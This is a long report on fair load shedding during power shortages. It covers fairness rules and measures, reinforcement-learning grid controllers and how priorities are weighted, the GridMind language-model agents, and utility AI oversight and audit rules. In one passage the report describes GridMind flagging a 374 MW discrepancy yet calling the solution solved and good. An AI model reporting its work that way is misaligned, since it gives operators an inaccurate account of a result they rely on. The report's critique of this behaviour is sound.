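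In their example, three homes need two units each and the supply is four. Homes 1 and 3 have their own lines from the station, but home 2 gets its power through home 1. Homes 2 and 3 can't be on together, because home 1 would also be on and the total would be six. The best plan gives homes 2 and 3 power for half the time each and home 1 power all the time. Strict equality would switch home 1 off for half the time too, without helping anyone. Leximin allows home 1 to stay on, and it would also allow a hospital's neighbours to keep power that they have only because the utility can't switch them separately.

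Finding the exact answer is hard. Suppose four homes draw 3, 5, 6 and 10 kilowatts and the supply is 12, half of their total. Everyone can have power half the time only if the homes can be split into two groups that each draw 12 kilowatts, and they can't. If the largest home drew 8 instead and the supply were 11, the groups 3 + 8 and 5 + 6 would work. Checking whether such a split exists is an NP-hard problem, meaning nobody knows a method that stays fast in every case as the number of homes grows. Hartman and colleagues prove that fair division of electricity is at least as hard, even without the constraint on lines.

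A fast approximation method works for networks that branch like a tree, as many local networks do. It gives each household a weight and looks for the group with the greatest total weight that the supply can serve. A previously published procedure uses this step to work out how long to supply each of several groups. A planner can ask for a result within 1 percent of the best, or closer with more computing time.

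Philosophers associate concern for the worst-off with John Rawls. Its appeal is that the person with the least has the strongest complaint. The usual objection is that leximin lets a tiny gain for the worst-off outweigh any loss to others. If three feeders could get either 4 hours of power each or 3.9, 6 and 6 hours, leximin picks the first option, which takes two hours from each of two feeders to give the third six more minutes.

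Threshold rules address this by helping the worst-off up to a set level and then maximising the total. In the example, a limit of four hours off per feeder raises the loss from $300,000 to $360,000, a small increase compared with the cost of equal turns. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, though a utility could base it on how long a house stays warm or a home battery lasts.

Leximin also leaves open what "worst-off" means. Measuring it by hours without power leads to equal turns, while measuring it by money lost gives the feeders 3.2, 2 and 0.8 hours off, so that each loses $160,000 and none can lose less without another losing more. Neither version spares the clinic. The rule would have to count harm to patients to do that, and it would then depend on the same judgements as protection by need.

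### What a fairness measure equalises

Engineers often reduce fairness to one number so that they can compare plans. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews these measures for local networks. Most of the studies it covers are about limits on rooftop solar panels rather than outages, but the formulas work for both. The review found that researchers often invent their own measures and seldom report what is lost by making a plan fairer.

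Jain's index, one of the most common measures of equality, divides the square of the sum of everyone's outcomes by the number of people times the sum of the squared outcomes. A score of 1 means perfect equality. Equal turns score 1 for hours with power but 0.74 for money lost. The plan that equalises money lost scores 1 for money lost and 0.94 for hours with power.

The choice of period can matter even more. When the housing feeder is off for all six hours, the index is 0.33 for hours off, 0.67 for hours with power during the shortage, and 0.98 for hours with power over the whole day. A utility could truthfully quote 0.98, but residents of the housing feeder would be right to find that figure absurd.

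The price of fairness is the share of total benefit that a plan gives up compared with the most efficient one. Full power for the six hours would be worth $1.98 million to the feeders' customers. The least-loss plan delivers $1.68 million of that and equal turns $1.32 million, so the price of fairness is 21 percent. Yet equal turns more than double the loss, from $300,000 to $660,000. Including feeders that never lose power in the calculation would shrink the percentage further without changing anything for the people affected.

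Measures also differ in what they count. Under equal hours, a flat with one lamp is off for as long as a house with three air conditioners. If every home instead gave up the same amount of energy, a home that uses 1 kilowatt would be off three times as long as a home that uses 3. *Optimal Energy Rationing for Prepaid Electricity Customers* (2023) scores each appliance by the fraction of the time the household wanted it that it actually ran, regardless of how much power it draws. A lamp that ran for three of six wanted hours and a television that ran for one of two both score 0.5, and the household's own ranking of its appliances decides how much each score matters.

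In *Algorithms for Fair Load Shedding in Developing Countries*, Oluwasuji, Malik and colleagues (2018) tested how sharing outage hours equally affects households' comfort. No suitable data existed for Nigeria, so they used 13 summer weeks of records from 372 homes in Austin and kept only appliances common in both places, such as fridges and air conditioners. They measured the discomfort of an hour's outage by dividing the household's usual consumption in that hour by its consumption in its busiest hour of the week. An outage in the busiest hour scores 1, and one in a quiet hour scores close to 0.

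Three of the four algorithms worked in rounds, disconnecting every home once before starting the next round. Under all three, the number of disconnections per home differed by at most one, but discomfort varied widely. With the algorithm that disconnected the heaviest users first in each round, one household accumulated 174 points of discomfort and another only 48.

Another algorithm first disconnected the homes where people would mind least, but it caused more discomfort in total. Those homes were using little electricity at the time, so each disconnection saved little power and the algorithm had to make many more of them, 95,538 compared with 74,857.

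A follow-up study, *Solving the fair electric load shedding problem in developing countries* (2019), used 367 homes and added programs that plan a whole day at once. These programs guarantee each home a minimum number of hours of electricity, a minimum share of its comfort and a minimum share of its demand. The table compares the heaviest-users-first algorithm with the program that supplies as much electricity as possible within those guarantees.

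| Over 2,184 hours | Heaviest users first, in turn | Whole-day plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with power, worst-off home | 1,764 | 1,922 |
| Gap between best-off and worst-off home | 1 hour | 71 hours |
| Share of comfort, worst-off home | 67% | 83% |
| Gap in comfort | 25 points | 9 points |
| Share of demand supplied, worst-off home | 66% | 83% |
| Gap in demand supplied | 28 points | 11 points |

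The worst-off home under the whole-day plan had more hours of power than the best-off home under equal turns. Judging the two plans only by the gap in hours between homes would favour equal turns, even though it gave every household fewer hours. A second program, which maximised total comfort, did slightly worse for the worst-off home, which got 81 percent of its comfort.

The shortage in these tests was mild. Oluwasuji and colleagues set each day's supply equal to that day's average demand, so supply fell short only when demand was above average, and the programs could guarantee every home at least 21 hours of power a day. Texas utilities could not have guaranteed that in February 2021. The programs also relied on good forecasts. When the researchers made the forecasts much less accurate, the share of demand that the electricity-maximising program could guarantee fell from 80 to 71 percent.

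Consumption is a questionable measure of comfort. Dividing each home's consumption by its peak stops large houses from counting for more than small ones, but a ventilator that uses a little power steadily all night would barely count in a home where the air conditioner sets the peak. A family that keeps the heating off to save money would appear not to need it.

Public opinion might help to choose between these measures, but the Hobby School's question about equitable cuts is of little use because it didn't define "equitable". Respondents could take it to mean equal hours, protection for the sick or something else.

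## Simulation tests of AI controllers and how priorities are written into them

An idea of fairness can affect an emergency only after someone turns it into instructions that a controller can follow. For most AI controllers, those instructions are an objective function, a quantity that engineers build or train the software to maximize or minimize. Researchers have tested many such functions on simulated grids, most of which measure voltage, frequency and the total load cut. Few distinguish one customer from another.

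### Learning to shed load by trial and error

Trained policies usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions on a simulated grid and gradually shifts towards those that earn the highest total reward. *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) was an early demonstration.

The controller dealt with low voltage rather than a shortage of generation. After a short circuit, the motors in air conditioners can stall and keep the voltage low for several seconds. Relays at each substation then cut load in steps, but they don't coordinate, so they can cut more than necessary.

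The researchers used the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard model grid with 39 junctions, or buses, and let the controller cut load at three of them. The same cycle repeats every tenth of a second:

1. The controller receives eight voltage readings and the share of load still connected at each of the three buses. It also has the previous nine sets of readings, which show whether the voltage is recovering.
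2. At each bus it can either do nothing or cut 20 percent of the original load, which makes eight possible combinations. A neural network estimates the total future reward from each one, and the controller normally picks the highest. Early in training it picks at random instead, so that it tries a wide range of actions.
3. The simulator calculates the new voltages, the objective function turns them into a reward, and the training program adjusts the network's estimates.

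The best possible reward is zero, and the controller loses points in four ways.

| Event | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Voltage below the required level | 260 × the shortfall, at each bus and each step |
| Load cut | 150 × the amount |
| Attempt to cut load at a bus that has none left | 3 |
| Any voltage still under 95% of normal four seconds after the fault ends | 1,000 |

The required level starts at 70 percent of normal voltage and rises to 95 percent after a second and a half. Suppose one bus is at 85 percent when the requirement is 90. The controller loses 13 points for the shortfall of 0.05, and another 13 at every step until the voltage recovers. Cutting 0.1 units of load, in the study's own units, carries a one-time penalty of 15 points. The cut is worth making if it ends the dip two steps sooner.

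The researchers chose the 260 and the 150 by trying several combinations and keeping the one that performed best. These two numbers determine how much load the controller will cut to shorten a voltage dip, so the researchers made that tradeoff while tuning their software. The formula also treats load at all three buses alike, so it would give no priority to a bus that supplied a hospital.

Huang and colleagues trained the controller for 21 hours, then tested it on 960 simulated cases, 462 of which required load shedding. It scored better than the relays in 92 percent of those 462 cases. They also compared it with model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best plan from a mathematical model of the grid. The learned controller scored better 57 percent of the time when that model was accurate, and 91 percent of the time when the model had a 10 percent error in how the motors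 stall. All these comparisons used the controller's own training objective as the score, which the relays' fixed settings do not take into account.

*Multi-objective deep reinforcement learning for frequency emergency control* (2026) describes a controller for the same 39-bus grid that cuts load in stages and adjusts generators. The controller kept the frequency above 59.58 Hz, higher than the 59.4 Hz at which Texas generators start their nine-minute timer, and brought it back to 59.91 Hz within 40 seconds. It also cut much less load than an earlier learned controller. Its objective function penalises poor frequency, poor voltage and the cost of control.

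The numbers in these functions sometimes imply values that nobody would defend. In *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) trained a controller to stop cascades, in which the failure of one power line overloads others. The controller disconnects lines deliberately, and the simulator sheds load proportionally wherever supply still falls short. The formula deducts about one point for each line that fails, but only half a point for losing half of all remaining load. The researchers wanted the parts of the formula to have similar weights so that none would dominate, which is a reasonable way to set up training. They weren't trying to estimate what electricity is worth to the people who use it, but a utility that adopted the formula would also adopt its implied valuation.

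### Weights, and how a hospital loses power

The simplest way to add a priority list to an objective function is to give each customer a weight. Suppose critical energy counts ten times as much as other energy, and the voltage is collapsing on a line that supplies a 2 MW hospital. The controller could solve the problem by cutting off either the hospital or 25 MW of homes for an hour. It would have to cut more power to the homes because they are further away and affect that line less. The penalty is 20 points for the hospital (2 MWh × 10) and 25 for the homes (25 MWh × 1), so the controller cuts off the hospital.

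The software has worked as designed. Whoever chose the weight of ten accepted this trade, probably without noticing. A weight above 12.5 would keep the hospital's power on here, but if keeping it on meant cutting 40 MWh of supply to homes, the weight would have to be above 20.

Weights are much safer when the only problem is a shortage of power and the controller can divide the supply into any amounts. Each kilowatt then goes to the customer with the highest weight, and a weight of 1.1 protects the hospital as well as a weight of 10. Weights are less safe when each switch controls many customers, as feeder breakers do, or when the location of a cut matters.

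Abdeen, Gill and Jin (2026), in *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience*, tested weights under the easier conditions. They studied restoration, the reverse of load shedding. After a local network loses its connection to the main grid, the controller decides which customers to reconnect using batteries, wind, solar power and a small fuel-burning turbine. Their main test network had 13 buses and 15 critical loads, weighted from 0.2 to 1.0. They assumed that smart switches could supply any fraction of a customer's demand. The controller earned points for weighted power supplied and lost points for taking power back from a customer it had already reconnected.

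The researchers trained the controller on 32 restoration tasks before testing it on new ones. Across 15 test scenarios, it restored 96 percent of load within six hours, and the average outage lasted 135 minutes. Model predictive control restored 82 percent, with an average outage of 185 minutes. In one scenario that the researchers examined closely, model predictive control reconnected many high-priority customers early, while the wind was strong, and had to cut some of them off again when the wind dropped. The learned controller reconnected fewer at first and stored the surplus energy in batteries.

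Much of the difference comes from forecast accuracy. In a separate comparison, model predictive control scored 19.98 with perfect forecasts and a simpler learned controller scored 18.95. With forecast errors of 25 percent, model predictive control fell to 12.86 and the learned controller to 16.64. A utility with good forecasts might therefore gain little from the learned controller. The 96 percent figure also combines all loads, so it doesn't show whether customers with a weight of 1.0 fared better than those with 0.2.

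Abdeen and colleagues penalized voltage violations by 100 million times their square. If one bus is outside its limits by a thousandth of normal voltage for one five-minute step, the controller loses 100 points, about five times what the best controllers earned in six hours. The penalty therefore works almost like a prohibition, whereas the customers' weights differ by at most a factor of five.

Alotaibi (2026), in *Resilience Enhancement of Post-Disaster Power Distribution Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorted 17 critical loads into three tiers on a model feeder with 123 nodes. The controller ran five batteries over 36 hours. With sufficient resources, it scored 0.94 for priority-weighted service, compared with 0.80 for a greedy baseline, which takes whatever looks best at each step. It also stayed much closer to the network's electrical limits, even when resources were scarce,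 with a violation score of about 0.009 against 0.388 to 0.667 for the baseline. The gain in priority service thus comes from the case with sufficient resources, where a priority list matters least. Under scarcity, Alotaibi presents the controller's main achievement as keeping the network within its limits. The dissertation reports service rates for each tier, which is unusual in this field.

### Hard constraints and the case with no answer

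A hard constraint is a limit the controller may not cross, whatever the gain. The easiest kind to enforce is a ban on an action. The programmer removes the hospital's breaker from the switches the controller can operate, so it can no longer choose the 20-point plan. It takes the 25-point plan instead, and would take a 2,500-point plan if that were the lowest-scoring one left. In Huang and colleagues' test, a ban on cuts at one of the three buses would have left four of the eight combinations.

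The ban stops the controller from opening the hospital's breaker, but the hospital can still lose power if a line fails or the grid collapses. Limits on outcomes such as voltage are harder to enforce because the controller affects those outcomes only indirectly. Abdeen and colleagues gave this as their reason for using a penalty instead.

Another approach is to simulate each action before carrying it out. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a safety shield that does this for a controller rearranging the connections between power lines. If the simulation predicts that any line will exceed 98 percent of its capacity, the shield blocks the action and the controller does nothing for that step.

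Doing nothing can be the worst choice in a power shortage, though it is often a sensible default when the grid has enough power. Suppose Austin's control room has to shed 36 MW, but the feeders it is allowed to cut carry only 30 MW. An optimiser with a hard constraint will find no solution, and a shield that protects the hospital's feeder will block every plan that reaches 36 MW. If the controller then does nothing, the frequency could keep falling until relays cut their circuits regardless of what those circuits supply, or until generators disconnect.

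Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what the controller does when the permitted actions can't shed enough load. A reasonable fallback would be to cut the permitted 30 MW at once and tell the operator that 6 MW is still missing. The controller could then wait for a person to release some protected feeders, or follow a second list that the utility had approved beforehand. That list might start with hospitals whose backup generators had recently passed a test. Waiting makes sense while reserves are shrinking slowly, but it makes much less sense once the power plants' nine-minute timer is running. Austin Energy came close to needing such a list in February 2021, when it warned that it might have to cut circuits serving hospitals.

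Researchers also use "constraint" for a weaker rule that allows violations up to a set limit, or budget. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a collection of simulated control problems, includes a task that rewards the controller for reducing energy losses and sets a budget for how often voltages may leave the safe range. These aims conflict because cutting losses tends to push voltages towards their limits. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Frequency and Voltage-Constrained Networked Microgrid Restoration*, by Selim, Zhao and colleagues, sets a 5 percent budget for violations of rules on how power sources share the load. Equipment can often tolerate brief violations, but if a utility applied the same budget to hospitals, a controller could cut one off in 10 of 200 emergencies and still count as safe.

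*RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for grid controllers, counts load shedding as a violation. Its indicator has the same value whenever generation is below demand, whether the shortfall is 1 MW or 10,000 MW. Training a controller this way discourages load shedding but gives no guidance on whom to cut when it is unavoidable.

### Strict ordering

Strict ordering ranks the aims and never sacrifices a higher one for a lower one. The program first finds the smallest amount of critical energy it can leave unserved. It keeps only the plans that achieve this, picks those that cut the least from the next tier, and continues down the list. The Federal Power Commission's 1973 ranking of gas customers followed the same principle. So does the leximin rule in *Fairly Wired*, except that it ranks households by how long they have power rather than by category.

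The table compares the three methods, assuming that the weighted controller also faces a very large penalty for failing to shed enough.

| Choice | Weights of 10 and 1 | Hard constraint | Strict ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital (2 MWh) or 25 MWh of homes | Cuts the hospital | Cuts the homes | Cuts the homes |
| Hospital (2 MWh) or 15 MWh of homes | Cuts the homes | Cuts the homes | Cuts the homes |
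| All homes already off, 2 MW still to shed | Cuts the hospital | Finds no valid plan | Cuts the hospital |

Strict ordering protects the hospital for as long as possible and still produces an answer when nothing else is left to cut. However, it gives lower tiers no weight against higher ones. If hospitals were in the first tier and nursing homes in the second, the program would cut off every nursing home in the city to spare one hospital a minute without power. Engineers can soften this by treating small differences in the top tier as ties, but they then have to decide how small a difference counts as a tie. The boundaries between tiers also become extremely important, which gives every facility just below one a reason to lobby for promotion.

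Strict ordering is awkward for reinforcement learning, which normally maximises a single number, but widely spaced weights can imitate it. If an emergency puts at most 10,000 MWh of ordinary energy at stake and the smallest possible critical cut is 1 MWh, critical energy needs more than 10,000 times the weight of ordinary energy. Another tier above that, with just as much energy at stake in the tier below it, would need about 100 million times the weight. The choice between cutting one ordinary neighbourhood and another then barely affects the score, so the training program gets very little signal for learning which to cut.

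Dividing the job would be simpler. A learned model could forecast demand on each feeder, or decide how many megawatts to cut, and an ordinary optimiser could choose which feeders to disconnect by applying the ranking one tier at a time. An engineer could then read the ranking directly.

### Language-model agents

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) instead uses language models to operate engineering software. A user might type a request to raise the demand at bus 10 to 50 MW. The language model identifies the task, looks up the current state of the simulated network and calls a conventional program that recalculates how much each generator should produce. Other code checks the result, and the model explains it in plain language, under standing instructions never to invent numbers.

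One GridMind agent handles generation scheduling. It can solve a standard test grid, change the demand at a bus and report the network's status. Another agent analyzes line failures. Neither has a tool for shedding load or a list of critical customers. A user could lower the demand at one bus to see the effect, but would have to choose the bus.

The researchers tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All six solved the scheduling problem on a 118-bus grid every time. When asked for the five most critical lines on the same grid, five models gave identical lists and reported a worst overload of 137 percent. GPT-5 Mini listed one different line and reported 165 percent. The researchers had no reference answer for this task, so they could only check whether the models agreed. The answers took 25 to 93 seconds, and the slowest would use up almost a third of the first five minutes after a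 load-shedding order. Newer models have since replaced these, so the timings and the disagreement may no longer be representative.

A sample run that Jin and colleagues published shows a more lasting weakness. It listed 4,242 MW of demand but only 3,868 MW of generation, leaving 374 MW, about 9 percent of demand, unexplained. GridMind pointed out the gap and suggested possible reasons, including that the solver had shed load without counting it in the totals. In the same reply, it described the problem as solved and the quality of the solution as good. The missing 374 MW would be the most important figure for an operator deciding how much load to shed.

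*GridMind*, an article from Argonne National Laboratory, which developed the system, calls the system a "co-pilot" that does not replace operators. Kibaek Kim, one of the developers, says in the article that all numerical results come from trusted tools and pass a check before they reach the user. This guards well against invented numbers, but the sample run shows that real output from a trusted solver can still be misleading.

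If such an agent could open feeders, the location of the priority list would matter a great deal. The model would usually follow a list in its instructions, but a list built into the switching tool could work as a hard constraint, because the tool would refuse to open a protected feeder regardless of what the model wrote.

### Equal waits for repairs

*Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (Dehghani, Salimi and Nazaripouya, 2026) makes fairness an explicit goal, though for sending out repair crews rather than for shedding load. Its method uses optimisation without learning.

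Dehghani and colleagues give each crew a zone of the utility's territory and adjust the boundaries until every crew can expect the same workload. They shrink zones with more than their share of expected faults and enlarge the neighbouring ones. If each crew were instead sent to the faults nearest its depot, customers in zones with many faults would wait longer. Within its zone, each crew plans a short route through the waiting faults, completes a randomly chosen stretch of it and then plans again to include any new faults.

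They compared the two methods on three linked model networks of 69 buses each, with five crews working at 99 percent of their capacity.

| Result | Nearest depot | Equal workload |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait | 4.55 hours | 4.43 hours |
| Shortest wait | 3.99 hours | 4.19 hours |
| Most faults in one zone | 116 | 95 |
| Fewest faults in one zone | 58 | 86 |
| Unserved load after 30 days | About 12% | About 2% |

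The gap between the longest and shortest waits narrowed from 33 minutes to 14. The longest wait fell by seven minutes and the shortest rose by twelve, so most of the narrowing came from making the best-served zone wait longer.

The drop in unserved load looks more impressive, but it is hard to reconcile with waits that differ by minutes. The paper's standard deviations for waiting times, 6.03 and 2.87 hours, are also impossible because they exceed the gap between the longest and shortest waits. The narrower range of waits and the more even division of faults among crews are better evidence that the method balances their work.

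Fairness here means that the expected wait is the same wherever a fault occurs. The study did not compare customers by income, race or medical need, and its objective counts restored load without weighting it by who uses it. The simulation also treated faults as equally likely everywhere, whereas a real storm can damage some districts far more than others.

### From test grids to a real emergency

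These test grids are far smaller than utility networks. Huang and colleagues' controller chose from eight combinations at each step, while a utility with 100 eligible feeders has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, a 31-digit number. Abdeen and colleagues moved from a 13-bus network to a 123-bus one with little extra training time, which is encouraging, but the larger network had only 20 critical loads.

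The baselines are sometimes weak as well. *Adaptive Line Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026) cites an earlier load-shedding controller that outperformed fixed and random strategies. Utilities don't shed load at random, so beating a random strategy is little evidence that the controller would improve on current practice. A more useful comparison would be with the one-button rotation programs that some Texas operators already have.

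Very few of these studies measure who lost power, although a simulator makes this easy by recording whether every load was on or off at every step. Researchers in Texas had to estimate this kind of information from satellite images. The standard test grids don't include residents, so a researcher would have to assign households, incomes and medical needs to each bus, perhaps from census data, and then report hours without power for each group as well as the totals.

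Conditions absent from training are a serious risk. The 2026 frequency controller coped with demand between 90 and 110 percent of normal and with communication delays of up to 0.8 seconds. In February 2021, by contrast, ERCOT ordered cuts of up to 28 percent of its peak load. Abdeen and colleagues held each customer's demand constant, so their controller never encountered cold load pickup, the surge in demand when a feeder comes back on. Neither their network nor the grid used by Huang and colleagues includes gas compressors whose loss would shut down a power station an hour later, so a controller trained on either could not learn that some cuts make the shortage worse.

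Extra practice can help a controller adapt to a new task. Abdeen and colleagues' controller needed only two to four practice runs, but on one of six new tasks it started out worse than a controller without the earlier training. A utility would have to do this practice during an emergency, on a simulator that matched the damaged grid.

Better data may also help. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) examines controllers that face more uncertain demand after their training has ended. In a related test that used a simple rule instead of a learned controller, correcting the noisy demand readings kept the simulated grid running much longer.

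All three ways of encoding priorities would fail if the priority list were outdated. If a dialysis clinic has moved, or a utility has switched a hospital to another feeder during repairs, a hard constraint will protect the wrong breaker. Alotaibi and Abdeen and colleagues both kept the network layout fixed during each test and varied conditions such as forecasts, faults and available power, but not the accuracy of the list. Researchers could easily test this by deleting one critical load in ten from the list the controller receives, scoring the results against the full list, and counting how many of the omitted customers lose power.

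## What utilities let AI do now, and whether its decisions can be audited

By late 2026, the AI in grid control rooms mostly forecast demand, searched documents and made recommendations to staff. An AI controller can cut off a whole district of a simulated grid without asking anyone, but no public document or news report describes a utility or grid operator that lets one shed load on a real grid without a person's approval. One might do so privately, since utilities publish little about their control software, but that would be surprising because most grid operators don't yet use AI even for daily forecasting.

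### AI in the control room

The best-documented case is Genie, a set of language-model tools that the software company Open Access Technology International (OATI) built for the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of that state's grid. In July 2025, Latitude Media paraphrased OATI's Abhimanyu Thakur as saying that Genie would make California the first state to "actively manage power outages with AI". "Outages" here has the grid operators' meaning of equipment that is out of service, such as a line down for maintenance, rather than load shedding. The owners of lines and power stations send CAISO hundreds of outage requests a day, and its staff check how each would affect reliability, the market and customers.

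Genie helps staff with the reading. One of its agents picks out keywords from a request and its attached notes, then flags discrepancies. Another looks for similar past outages, and others write nightly summaries. Thakur gave the example of an operator who needs three documents out of hundreds and gets them at once, with the important paragraphs marked. Staff still decide whether to grant the request. A bad recommendation could do harm, for instance by leading them to take two important lines out of service when power is short, but Genie has no part in choosing which customers to cut off.

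CAISO's operators were testing four agents one at a time that July because, as Thakur put it, AI systems can hallucinate. OATI hoped to build the pilot into CAISO's outage software by December, but it is unclear whether that happened. The first measure of success was to be the time operators spend on each review, which is easy to count but a poor guide to quality, because a tool that led people to skim would also reduce it.

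ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, describes a similar role for AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists uses of machine learning in planning and operations. For real-time work, it describes tools that give operators insights and recommendations to help them decide faster. ERCOT decides how many megawatts to cut, and utilities choose which feeders to disconnect, so even a fully automated tool in ERCOT's control room would set the size of a cut but not which customers lose power. CIGRE, the international engineers' association, takes a similar view in *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, which mentions forecasting, maintenance planning and support for human operators.

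The US Department of Energy wants to go further. In July, Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the department's Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science and energy, is paying for tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Managing operations could one day include switching. The tools are still under development, and a utility would still have to decide how much to let them do.

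Self-healing networks come closest to switching without supervision. When a tree brings down a line, automatic switches isolate the damaged section and supply the customers beyond it from another feeder. Many utilities already do this with fixed rules rather than machine learning. The Federation of American Scientists would like AI to do it, and its paper *Unlocking AI’s Grid Modernization Potential* scores 14 possible uses of AI on the grid from 0 to 5 for readiness and for impact. Resilience uses, which include self-healing, average 3.4 for readiness, while planning uses average 2.3. The scores are only a rough guide because they are one author's judgement and a language model helped to refine the scale.

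Self-healing software doesn't need to rank customers because it disconnects a section that has already failed, whereas load shedding cuts off people whose line still works. Both use remote-controlled switches, so a utility could move from self-healing to load shedding with little new hardware.

| System | What it decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Under-frequency relay | When to open a feeder chosen in advance | The relay |
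| One-button rotation program in Texas | Which eligible feeders to open, and in what order | The program, after staff start it |
| Self-healing network | How to isolate a fault and reroute power | The program, often without approval |
| Genie | Which documents, past cases and discrepancies to show | CAISO's staff |
| AI controller for load shedding | Whose power to cut | No public example |

Nothing in the first three rows requires AI. Utilities have long let machines open feeders, provided people chose the feeders or wrote the rules beforehand.

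### New York's inventory

On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to describe every use of AI in their operations. So far this is an inquiry with no findings, although Walton (2026) called it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. The utilities had 60 days, until November 16, to file an inventory and their AI policies and procedures. The commission plans to compare those procedures with commonly accepted governance frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that reports will be due twice a year, and that utilities must state what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI.

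The commission's worries include hallucinations, bias, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The publicly known uses are more routine. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections and detecting early signs of equipment trouble. National Grid uses GridCARE to find spare capacity for large customers, and the New York Power Authority analyses drone images of trees near its lines.

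The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that pursues human-defined objectives and can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Read literally, this would cover an ordinary optimiser that picks feeders from a table, and perhaps a one-button rotation program. That breadth is useful here because a priority list matters just as much in a program that doesn't use machine learning.

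The commission can use an inventory to find out whether a utility owns software that may open feeders, but not to learn why the software opened a particular feeder at 1:50 a.m. one day in February.

### Records that utilities may not have

*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites one expert who said that most utilities would be unable to trace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons afterwards. This is one person's impression, not a survey, but it is plausible because utilities mainly use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. If a forecast is wrong, an engineer can compare it with what happened and improve the model without a record of what the software read on a particular day. But a household that loses power for twelve hours will want to know why, and the utility would need that record to explain it.

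Auditors need more than a saved copy of the model to reconstruct a load-shedding decision. Dvorackova (2026) points out in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* that AI behaviour also depends on data, configurations and policies. Some models are also nondeterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs. Suppose a utility sheds load on Sunday and corrects its register of critical customers on Monday. An auditor who runs the same controller on Tuesday will get a plan based on the corrected register, and may conclude that the controller protected a dialysis clinic it actually cut off.

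The evidence needed for an audit may also belong to another organisation. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that under EU law, the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. The same could easily happen with a load-shedding plan that relies on one vendor's forecast, another's language model and the utility's breaker records. Genie's models run in OATI's data centres, so CAISO would presumably need OATI's help to reconstruct a recommendation. A utility can arrange access to the evidence in its contracts, but it has to do so before the emergency.

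FAS found that current regulation also leaves it unclear how companies should explain, validate or audit AI planning tools. Utilities are unlikely to give AI harder decisions while this remains unclear. *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*, from Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative, describes a meeting of utility organisations whose participants named trusted data, validation and regulatory confidence among the conditions for adopting AI.

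### American guidance and European duties

In North America, binding rules mostly cover people and results. NERC's standard on operator credentials requires transmission operators to staff their real-time desks with certified operators, whatever software they use. The standard doesn't reserve any decisions for these certified operators, and it doesn't apply to a distribution utility that only opens feeders on instruction. NERC's guidelines and white papers, including any on AI in real-time operations, are voluntary.

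The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, has published principles for adding AI to operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants* (Wills) lists four principles, beginning with understanding AI and considering its use. A utility could ignore them without violating any reliability standard.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) goes further on paper by classifying as high-risk any AI system meant to be a safety component in the supply of electricity. The Act defines a safety component partly as one whose failure endangers people or property. A controller that sheds load to prevent a blackout would probably count as high-risk, but a document-search tool like Genie might not, because the Act exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks.

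Developers of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, make it log events automatically, and design it so that people can override or stop it. The utility must assign competent staff to monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. FERC and NERC took about nine months to publish their full report on the February 2021 storm, so a utility that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted them before investigators finished.

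These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as electricity supply, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules.

The Act also exempts critical infrastructure from two provisions that matter for load shedding. The first gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. The second requires some organisations to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. A bank customer in Madrid could use the first provision to demand an explanation of an AI-assisted refusal of credit, but a neighbour whose feeder a controller had switched off could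 not. The neighbour also could not request the controller's logs, although a regulator could.

### Approval in minutes

Much of this depends on how thoroughly a person can check a plan before approving it. ERCOT's third load-shedding order in February 2021, at 1:50 a.m., was for 3,000 MW. A utility responsible for 3.6 percent of that would have to cut 108 MW. If its feeders carry 3 MW each, its plan would list 36 of them. A reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each feeder would need 12 minutes, but ERCOT issued its next order five minutes after the third.

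With only a few minutes available, nobody reviews the whole plan. The software can show only the exceptions, such as feeders that serve a critical customer or have been off longer than the rest. A reviewer can check three exceptions in a minute. But the software then chooses what the reviewer sees, and it won't flag a clinic that is missing from its records.

Operator approval is still worth having at this speed because a person can catch at a glance problems that software working from stale data may miss. The operator may have just heard by telephone that a hospital's generator has failed, or may notice that the plan adds up to 180 MW when the order was for 108.

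People also tend to accept what a machine proposes, particularly when it is usually right. The AI Act names this tendency, automation bias, as something overseers should be aware of, but awareness may not help much when they are tired at night. A utility could test how well its operators review plans by planting errors in drills. For example, it could list a hospital's feeder for disconnection in one of every twenty plans and count how often operators remove it. If they catch nine in ten of these errors with ten minutes to look but only three in ten with one minute, the one-minute approval is mostly a formality.

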